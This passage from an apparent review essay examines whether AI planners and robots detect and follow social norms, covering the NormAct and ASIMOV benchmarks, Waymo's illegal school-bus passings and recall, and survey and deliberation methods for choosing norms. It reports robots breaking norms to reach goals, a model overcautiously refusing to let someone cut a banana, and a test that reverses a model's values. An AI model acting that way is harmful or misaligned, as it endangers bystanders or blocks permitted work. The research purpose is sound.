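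### When following the norm costs the errand

GPT-4o-mini also classified each failure by its main cause. In some failures, the planner missed the norm, meaning that its plan showed no sign that a norm was relevant. In others, it sacrificed the norm for the goal or the goal for the norm. As the hints became more explicit, the first kind of failure fell from 47.3% to 12.5% of trials, and the second rose from 6.8% to 21.9%.

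In the errand about directions, compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7% when Zhao and colleagues stated the rule against interrupting people who are talking. But the share of trials in which the planner both complied and asked somebody for directions fell from 56% to 42.7%. In half of all trials with the stated rule, the planner complied but seems to have spoken to nobody, although another person nearby was free to talk.

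The labels are rough. One of the researchers checked 120 of them, with GPT-4o-mini's answers visible, and agreed with 97. Some of the shift also follows from the definitions, since a planner can hardly miss a norm written in its instructions. But the total failure rate, which doesn't depend on the labels, fell from 79.7% to 49.4%.

Telling a planner the norm therefore helps, but the planner still needs a way to combine the norm with its task, such as weights, filters or a priority order. These planners had no such method and received the norm only as a sentence added to the instruction.

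### General norms and particular facts

Zhao and colleagues then kept the planner fixed, using Gemini 3 Pro, and varied the kind of help it got.

| Extra information | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint written by a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
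| Stated rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The general norms came from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms for everyday situations. A search program picked five for each scene, based on the task, the visible objects and the place, but they barely helped. The human-written descriptions helped almost as much as the rule itself. For washing one's hands, the description was that a tap is visible at the sink and water is running.

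This suggests that the planner has more difficulty detecting that a norm applies than learning the norm. Gemini 3 Pro has surely learned that people turn off taps, and the running water was in the picture, but it often connected the two only when somebody mentioned the water. In Malle, Bello and Scheutz's account of norm competence, the context should activate the norm. Here, the visible context did not do so reliably.

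This conclusion is weaker because nobody checked whether the five norms from the database were relevant to the scene. If the search returned rules about table manners for a scene with a queue, the result would reflect a poor search rather than the value of knowing norms.

The descriptions were also less neutral than the researchers intended. The one for the friend's ball placed it in someone else's bedroom and included the sentence "You need to consider whether you should enter", which is close to stating the norm. Even the plainer descriptions came from people who knew which norm was at stake and therefore which facts to mention. The 67.1% figure probably overstates how well the planner would do with neutral descriptions, but it does show that the planner can usually work out what to do once somebody has picked out the few facts that matter.

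Picking out the relevant norms automatically is harder. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model, NormPredictor, to write a hint for the planner from the picture and the goal. Compliance rose to 50.2%. When they withheld the picture from NormPredictor, the share of trials that satisfied both goal and norm fell from 46% to 15.8%, so its hints did depend on the scene. But its 1,100 training images showed the same eleven kinds of errand as the test, so it had already learned which norms to look for. It still identified the right norm in only 67.3% of scenes, and in a household it would soon face other kinds of errand.

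### Did the planners take the instruction as complete?

The planners may instead have identified the norms but treated the instruction as a complete statement of what the user wanted. Developers have good reason to train models to stick to the request, because an assistant that keeps adding things nobody asked for can be annoying.

This reading fits three of the errands well. The planner has to mop a floor, eat bread or wash its hands, and it complies only if it also does the extra chore of putting the mop back, washing the bowl or turning off the tap. Planners never put the mop back or washed the bowl without a hint, and a planner that stops once the floor is clean has arguably misunderstood the job more than it has ignored a norm. However, leaving out these three errands raises average compliance without a hint only from 24.7% to 31.3%.

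In the other eight errands, the norm mostly concerns how the planner reaches the goal. Planners kept to the queue in 9.3% of trials, although an instruction to collect a toy doesn't give permission to push in front of people. The bedroom errand is less clear, because the friend has asked for help finding his own ball and the door is open, so many guests would take the request as permission to go in. Zhao and colleagues report no results for people doing the same errands, so it is hard to tell how many would fail this one.

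The category hint, which tells the planner that norms count without giving the rule, partly tests the rival reading. If planners had already recognised the norm and only needed to be told that it mattered, the hint should have worked nearly as well as the rule. But it produced 19 points of the 39-point improvement, and the rest came only when the planner had the rule.

The descriptions of facts fit both readings, so they don't show which is right. A planner may have failed to detect the running water until it received the description. Or it may have detected the water and then interpreted the description as a hint that somebody wanted it turned off, as people often do with such remarks.

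The rival reading therefore explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. It matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If planners only need to be told that norms count, a manufacturer can easily add one permanent sentence to the robot's instructions. NormAct suggests that this is worth doing, but that the robot would still break the norm more often than not.

### Tests that ask for a judgement

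Most earlier tests asked models to judge behaviour rather than plan it. EgoNormia, which Zhao and colleagues cite, tests how well models understand social norms in first-person video. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark does something similar for hazards. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built it from hospital injury reports and photographs of homes and offices. They had AI models edit the photographs to add a danger, such as a small child beside the robot. The model being tested gets the scene and an instruction, such as to ignore the child and crush the rubbish with the gripper, and has to decide whether the instruction is undesirable. Its score is how often it agrees with human judges, and guessing would get about 50%.

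Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the judges in 83.6% of cases. On the questions from injury reports alone, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo both scored about 90%.

Sermanet and colleagues then gave the model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language placed at the start of its instructions. They had AI models write most of these lists in three steps:

1. For each dangerous scene, a model writes a rule that would prevent the harm.
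2. A program merges thousands of these rules, dropping repetitions and conflicts.
3. A model invents a case in which a rule gives the wrong result and amends the rule to cover it. A ban on injuring humans would stop a robot surgeon from operating, for instance, so the amended rule asks it to minimise harm.

The best constitution scored 84.3% on the main measure, compared with 58.6% for the model without one. Both figures are averages of two tests, one under normal conditions and one in which the researchers told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed. The averages make constitutions look far more useful than they were in the normal test.

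| Rules given to the model | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Under normal conditions, a constitution of almost 300,000 characters added about four points, and a two-line one did slightly better. The long one's advantage is that it still works when somebody has tampered with the model, because a specific rule such as "stay inside the fence" leaves little room for interpretation by a model whose idea of goodness has been reversed. The comparison itself is tilted in favour of constitutions, because a model with one had to decide whether an instruction violated the rules, while a model without one had to decide whether it was undesirable, which Sermanet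 and colleagues acknowledge is a more ambiguous question.

Written rules also introduced new mistakes. In a live demonstration, the model would not let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

The difference between NormAct's 24.7% and ASIMOV's 83.6% doesn't measure the gap between judging and acting, because the two tested different models, ASIMOV is mostly about injuries rather than queues, and a model can get half of ASIMOV's yes-or-no questions right by chance. A simpler reason for the higher scores is that asking whether an instruction is undesirable prompts the model to look for something wrong, much as the category hint did in NormAct.

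### From naming a danger to avoiding it

A later version of the benchmark gives better evidence because it tests the same models on tasks gradually closer to action. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

These three models averaged 92.3% when they read a description of a scene and had to name the most likely injury. When they had to decide whether an action would make the injury more or less likely, the best score was 74%. In a third test, the model learned the limits of its robot body, for example that it can't lift anything over 20 kg, and had to point to the objects in a picture that it could safely handle. Models broke these limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

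The third task also requires a model to guess an object's weight from a picture, so scores didn't fall only because acting is harder than judging. But a robot has to do all of this at once. Giving the models more time to reason before they answered improved their results.

Other tests showed a sharper split between ability and safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in the AGENTSAFE benchmark, even models that perceived scenes well refused almost no hazardous instructions. In SafeAgentBench, agents rejected only 5–10% of them. In IS-Bench, prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to finish the task, which resembles the trade-off in NormAct. All three benchmarks used simulated or artificial households, and the first two date from 2024 and 2025.

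Results from physical robots are much scarcer. Google DeepMind's first report on its robot models, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), found that constitutions improved the models' answers on ASIMOV. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a robot with two models, one that plans and one that turns each step into movement, and reports that the newer planning model was better at recognising risks and when to intervene. The team compared how well its models handled objects on real robots, though over 90% of the test runs during development were in simulation. Both reports assess safety largely through questions about text, pictures and videos, and the answers don't show what the robot would do with a person in the room.

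Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the next version, released in July 2026, stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. This is closer to what a household needs to know, but it is the company's own claim, and the announcement doesn't give the number of trials. It is also a single rule that the designers had in mind from the start. Sharkey would call it a safety feature, and it doesn't require the robot to notice an unstated norm.

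Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person for help when it is unsure. This would test conduct more directly than the earlier versions did. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the document that accompanies the model, tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work, including healthcare. That warning would cover most of the care robots that philosophers and engineers imagine.

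Newer models have since replaced the three in NormAct. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six recent models four openly unsafe instructions, and GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. Refusing that is easier than noticing an unstated norm, because the harm is explicit in the instruction. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as robot controllers, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, and found serious safety risks. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 drops a phone into water. *LEASH* proposes adding three checkpoints that share one safety policy with the planner, similar to Neufeld's supervisor. Both studies are about physical harm, so they don't show whether newer models would wait in the queue more often than the 9.3% that NormAct found.

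## Whose norms count, and when a robot may break them

Even if a planner detected every norm in a scene, those norms would sometimes conflict over what the robot should do. This problem arises under all four views of ethical decision making. A designer who scores options must decide whose values to include, and one who limits the options must decide whose rules to use. A norm-competent robot must know which community's norms to follow. If people make the ethical decisions, they may disagree.

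### What people accept and what is acceptable

Dignum and colleagues think that asking the people who will live with the robot solves only part of the problem. When designers let a group discuss a question and then go by consensus or majority, the group accepts the result. But participation alone doesn't show that the result is morally acceptable, and it gives no way to compare the moral quality of the alternatives. For example, a family's majority vote to have the robot read the grandmother's letters aloud at breakfast wouldn't show that it is right to do this to her.

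A robot that learns from what people do has the same problem, even though nobody votes. Dignum and colleagues note that data about people include their prejudices and mistakes, and that a program built to find patterns will find those too. Making the program transparent lets people see the bias but doesn't remove it.

A robot shouldn't copy the "California stop", in which a driver slows down at a stop sign without coming to a halt. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) quotes a San Francisco resident who does this, though only when it's safe, and who dislikes being stuck behind a driverless car that stops completely on a quiet street. For drivers like her, the custom is close to a social norm. However, a child on a scooter bears much of the risk and has no say in the custom. The resident's defence also depends on her own judgement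 of when it's safe, and she doesn't entirely trust driverless cars to judge that. A company that programmed the habit into its cars would spread it to thousands at once.

A good method for choosing norms must therefore give grounds for criticising a bad norm and let the people affected predict and contest the robot's choice.

### A resident who doesn't take her medicine

A care robot may have to choose between what a user wants and what her care plan requires. Robin, which Dignum and colleagues describe, settles such conflicts with a ranking of values that somebody chose beforehand. The designers also draw a tree that links each value to norms and goals, so that anyone who questions the design can see the reasons for it. This helps people contest the robot's choices, but nothing in the ranking shows whether it is a good one. If Robin follows the wishes of the user's son and he is selfish,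 Robin has no basis for objecting.

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, give a robot fixed rules and let it bend them for somebody's good. Their simulated robot reminds an elderly resident to take her medicine. She puts the reminder off once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she hasn't taken the medicine. It has three options:

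- **Report** the missed dose to an off-site care worker immediately, which protects her health but interferes with her choice.
- **Record** it in a log that the care worker reads several times a week, which respects her choice but may harm her health.
- **Remind** her again.

One of the robot's rules forbids it to disobey the resident. Another requires it to report any dose that she acknowledged but didn't take, so just recording the dose breaks that rule. The robot may do it only if the action passes three checks:

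1. **Expert opinion.** The robot finds the three most similar cases in a collection judged by a practitioner with over ten years' experience in elder care. If those judgements don't support breaking the rule, the rule stands.
2. **Values.** The robot has a "character", which includes a number for how much it cares about the resident's autonomy and another for her wellbeing. The action must do enough for the value the expert wanted to protect, without doing too much damage to the other.
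3. **Risk.** A third number sets how much risk the robot will take.

The second check applies when an action bends a rule for the sake of one value, and it sets the lowest score the action may have on the other value. If the robot's preference for that other value is $C$ on a scale up to 10, the minimum score is $(C-10)/10$. A robot with a wellbeing preference of 3 will therefore respect the resident's autonomy even if the wellbeing score falls to −0.7, while a robot with a preference of 8 accepts no score below −0.2. The robot can also use its expert cases and character to reject an action that the rules allow.

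Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters with three kinds of medicine and either zero or two earlier missed doses. The simulated resident never took the medicine, however often the robot reminded her.

| Medicine and earlier missed doses | Favours autonomy, avoids risk | Favours autonomy, accepts risk | Moderate | Favours wellbeing, accepts risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, none | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then reports |
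| Painkiller, two | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
| Blood pressure drug, none | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reminds, then reports | Reports at once |
| Blood pressure drug, two | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |
| Insulin, none or two | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |

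Most people would probably accept that the robots leave the resident more freedom when a missed dose does less harm. When the danger was high, the expert agreed with the reporting rule, so the robot's character made no difference.

The oddest result comes from the robot that favours autonomy but avoids risk. It keeps reminding the resident to take a missed painkiller because it treats only recording the missed dose as too risky. Ramanayake and Nallur admit that this behaviour isn't ideal, but call it predictable because it fits the robot's character. A resident who has decided she doesn't need a painkiller may feel that this robot respects her choice less than one that records the missed dose and leaves her alone.

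Two ethicists rated every robot in every case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable), and 47 of the 48 ratings were 3 or higher. But the researchers had asked them to consider the robot's character, its rules and the expert's opinion, so the ratings partly measure whether the robot behaved as its designers intended. One ethicist gave both autonomy-favouring robots a 3 for reporting a missed dose of the blood pressure drug after two earlier misses, reasoning that robots with that character should have put autonomy first even against the expert's advice. An ethicist could hold that view and still think reporting was right.

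This method can identify bad norms only to a limited extent. The robot can depart from a bad rule if the practitioner disagreed with it in similar cases. If she and whoever wrote the rule share a prejudice, for example that old people have no business refusing medicine, the robot has no basis for departing from the rule.

This approach does better at letting people predict and contest the robot's decisions. The robot can state which rule it broke, which value the expert wanted to protect, and which stored cases led to the decision. A care home that disagrees can change those cases or adjust the robot's character. The main difficulty is that the same character has to cover every medicine. Ramanayake and Nallur concede that no setting would make the robot report a missed painkiller at once but only record a missed blood pressure tablet. A resident who fears pain more than a stroke could reasonably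 want the robot to do that.

### Law and common practice on the road

Driverless cars, which are robots already in public use, regularly face conflicts between the law and what drivers do. *Waymo's driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (electrive, 2025) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, made its cars more assertive because overly passive cars can disrupt traffic. Futurism repeats an example from Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, in which a delivery truck blocks the lane and the only way past is across a double yellow line. Drivers aren't supposed to cross the line, but they shouldn't obstruct traffic either. People carefully go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

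This exception seems reasonable because the line protects oncoming drivers, and a car with a clear view of the other lane can check that nobody is coming. An exception for a stopped school bus is harder to justify. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. A child may step out from behind the bus, where neither a driver nor a car's sensors can easily detect her. A robot has a better case for breaking a rule when it can check that the danger is absent than when the rule exists because drivers often can't check.

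Many people break the school bus rule anyway. On one day in the 2025–26 school year, 101,334 American bus drivers reported 56,024 illegal passings, according to School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease, Still Too Many*. An association of state school transport directors extrapolates this to more than 38.4 million a year. Passing the bus is still not a social norm, because people don't demand it of each other, but a car that learned only from what drivers do could learn to do it.

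Waymo's cars also passed school buses, apparently for a different reason. In October 2025, NHTSA (2025), the US regulator for vehicle safety, began investigating how Waymo had designed its cars to comply with school bus laws. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it had designed the cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and passed it illegally to follow the norm of keeping out of its way.

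Waymo linked 12 traffic citations, but no collisions, to this fault. In November it updated the software so that staying stopped for the bus takes priority over getting out of the way, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles.

The new priority didn't end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils. It sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus too.

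Neither the other drivers nor the person answering the car's question was a reliable guide here. If the car had copied the vehicles around it, it would have passed the bus without asking anyone. Asking a person was sensible, but it helps only if the person can see enough and answers carefully.

According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA opened another inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

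Waymo has also defended its record by comparing its cars with human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, it says it is confident that its cars do better around school buses, and mentions more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. CBS News reports about two dozen by Waymo there by January. These totals don't show who is safer, because people drive far more cars past far more buses. Even if Waymo is right, its cars only do better than a practice that nobody should accept. The law sets a higher standard, and Waymo seems to have partly accepted this, since it decided on the recall after reviewing how often human drivers pass buses illegally.

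The case also shows how hard it can be to predict a robot's behaviour. The instruction to avoid blocking priority vehicles had been in the software before August, but it caused this problem only after Waymo changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. A parent at a bus stop had no way to foresee that, and Waymo's engineers identified the cause only in October.

People could contest the cars' behaviour, but mostly from outside the company. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), an official at NHTSA, asked Waymo whether it had done so. The district told CBS News that the company had refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating after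 such violations. The question is fair because the district couldn't make Waymo stop, which left the decision to the company that was breaking the rule.

A driver should sometimes ignore an ordinary rule when someone with authority says so, as when a police officer waves cars through a red light. This is difficult for a robot, which has to work out whose instruction counts and whether it still applies. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view.

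### One community's norm against another's

People in different places also disagree about what a robot should do. Ramanayake and Nallur cite the Moral Machine experiment, a large international survey about driverless cars, as evidence that expectations vary with culture even in very simple dilemmas. They also cite work on elder-care robots in which people expected different behaviour from the same robot in different settings. These findings are a reason not to give every robot the same norms. But we can learn little from crash dilemmas about what families want from a care robot, and a survey of preferences can't show that each community's preference is right for that community.

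Dignum and colleagues think people everywhere share the same values at an abstract level but interpret them differently. Suppose a care home has residents from two communities. In one, adult children expect to hear about a parent's serious illness first and decide how much to tell her. In the other, the parent hears first and decides whom to tell. Both communities would say they are caring for her. Now suppose a resident asks the robot to read out a letter from the hospital, but her son has told it not to.

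The robot could follow whichever norm is more common in the home. This would make its behaviour easy to predict, but Ramanayake and Nallur warn that it can be wrong to impose a majority's values on a group with a different culture. The robot could instead follow the norm of the resident's own community, but this assumes that she agrees with it, and some people have given up their community's customs or never liked them.

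The home could ask each resident, when she moves in, what she wants to know and who else may know it. A resident who prefers her son to deal with the hospital can say so. This seems the best of the three options, because it respects the custom for those who want it without forcing it on anyone else. But it isn't neutral, because it gives the individual the final say, as one of the two communities already does. A defender of the other custom could object that even asking burdens her with a decision her family should make. The home would have to argue that her claim to her own medical information outweighs that objection, and a survey of local opinion can't show whether it does.

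Adapting robots to each place also takes a lot of work. Ramanayake and Nallur report an estimate by Cenci and colleagues that a driverless car guided by a rule book would need nearly 200 rules, in a few different orders, to suit a particular region. Cenci and colleagues also suggest writing the rules through a nationwide public consultation. Adjusting a few numbers for the robot's character takes much less work, but it only changes how the robot trades off autonomy and wellbeing and doesn't change who counts as entitled to decide.

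### Choosing norms with surveys and discussion

Designers who want to adapt a robot to a community can survey its members. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014), by the engineer AJung Moon, describes a pilot study of a robot that delivers mail and needs to use a lift. The researchers created twelve situations by varying whether the mail was urgent, whether another person was already in the lift or waiting for it, and whether that person was empty-handed, carrying heavy things or in a wheelchair. Eight people ranked four responses to each situation: letting the person go first, standing still, telling the person to get out, and explaining that the mail is urgent while asking if the person is in a hurry.

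When the mail was urgent, respondents preferred the robot to explain and ask, and liked it least when the robot did nothing. When the mail wasn't urgent, they wanted it to let the person go first. The researchers then trained a program by rewarding it for choosing the most appropriate response and penalizing it for choosing the least appropriate one, and ran it on a PR2, a large two-armed robot. The survey had already produced the best response for each of the twelve situations, so the robot could have looked it up without any training.

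A method like this can't detect a bad norm, because it treats the top-ranked response as the right one. If all eight people had wanted the robot to order wheelchair users out of the lift, the program would have rewarded the robot for doing so. With so few respondents, one or two unusual opinions could also change the result.

The robot's choices are easy to predict, at least in the twelve situations, because anyone can read the list. The preferred response to urgent mail also lets the other person contest the choice on the spot. Somebody late for a hospital appointment can say so, and the robot can wait. This is an advantage over a robot that silently follows a survey. But a person in a wheelchair may feel pressured to give way, and Moon accepts that someone who can't use the stairs may feel no obligation to leave the lift for a robot.

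Dignum and colleagues propose a method called MOOD, in which people discuss their reasons and don't just state a preference. It resembles the Delphi method, in which participants revise their opinions over several rounds after learning what the others think. Applied to the lift, it would work like this:

1. Participants rank the four responses.
2. For each response, they list the values it promotes and the values it harms. Telling the person to get out promotes punctuality, but harms courtesy and access for disabled people.
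3. They explain why they listed those values and how they understand them. One participant may think of access as having a lift in the building, while a wheelchair user may think of it as not having to argue for a place in it.
4. They rank the responses again and discuss what has changed.

Participants in MOOD are better placed than survey respondents to criticise a bad norm, because they have to say what each option would damage as well as what they like about it. Someone who had thought of the lift only in terms of speed may change her mind after hearing from a person who depends on it. MOOD measures what people accept after hearing each other's reasons, which may differ from the moral acceptability that Dignum and colleagues say it measures. For example, a group that shares a prejudice could discuss it at length and keep it.

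The result therefore depends heavily on who takes part. Dignum and colleagues want designers to disclose which groups they left out and why, who is paying for the robot, and how they settle disagreements, for example by majority or by giving some participants a veto. A veto for wheelchair users would stop everyone else from outvoting them on access to the lift. It would also let them block a rule others need, such as priority for a robot carrying a defibrillator, so the designers would have to decide which questions the veto covers.

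MOOD also gives people specific reasons to contest, if the designers publish them along with the chosen norm. A wheelchair user who wasn't in the group could point out a value that nobody listed and ask for another round of discussion. But when the robot meets a person in the lift whom the discussion didn't cover, it has to act before the group can meet again, and asking that person may be the best it can do.
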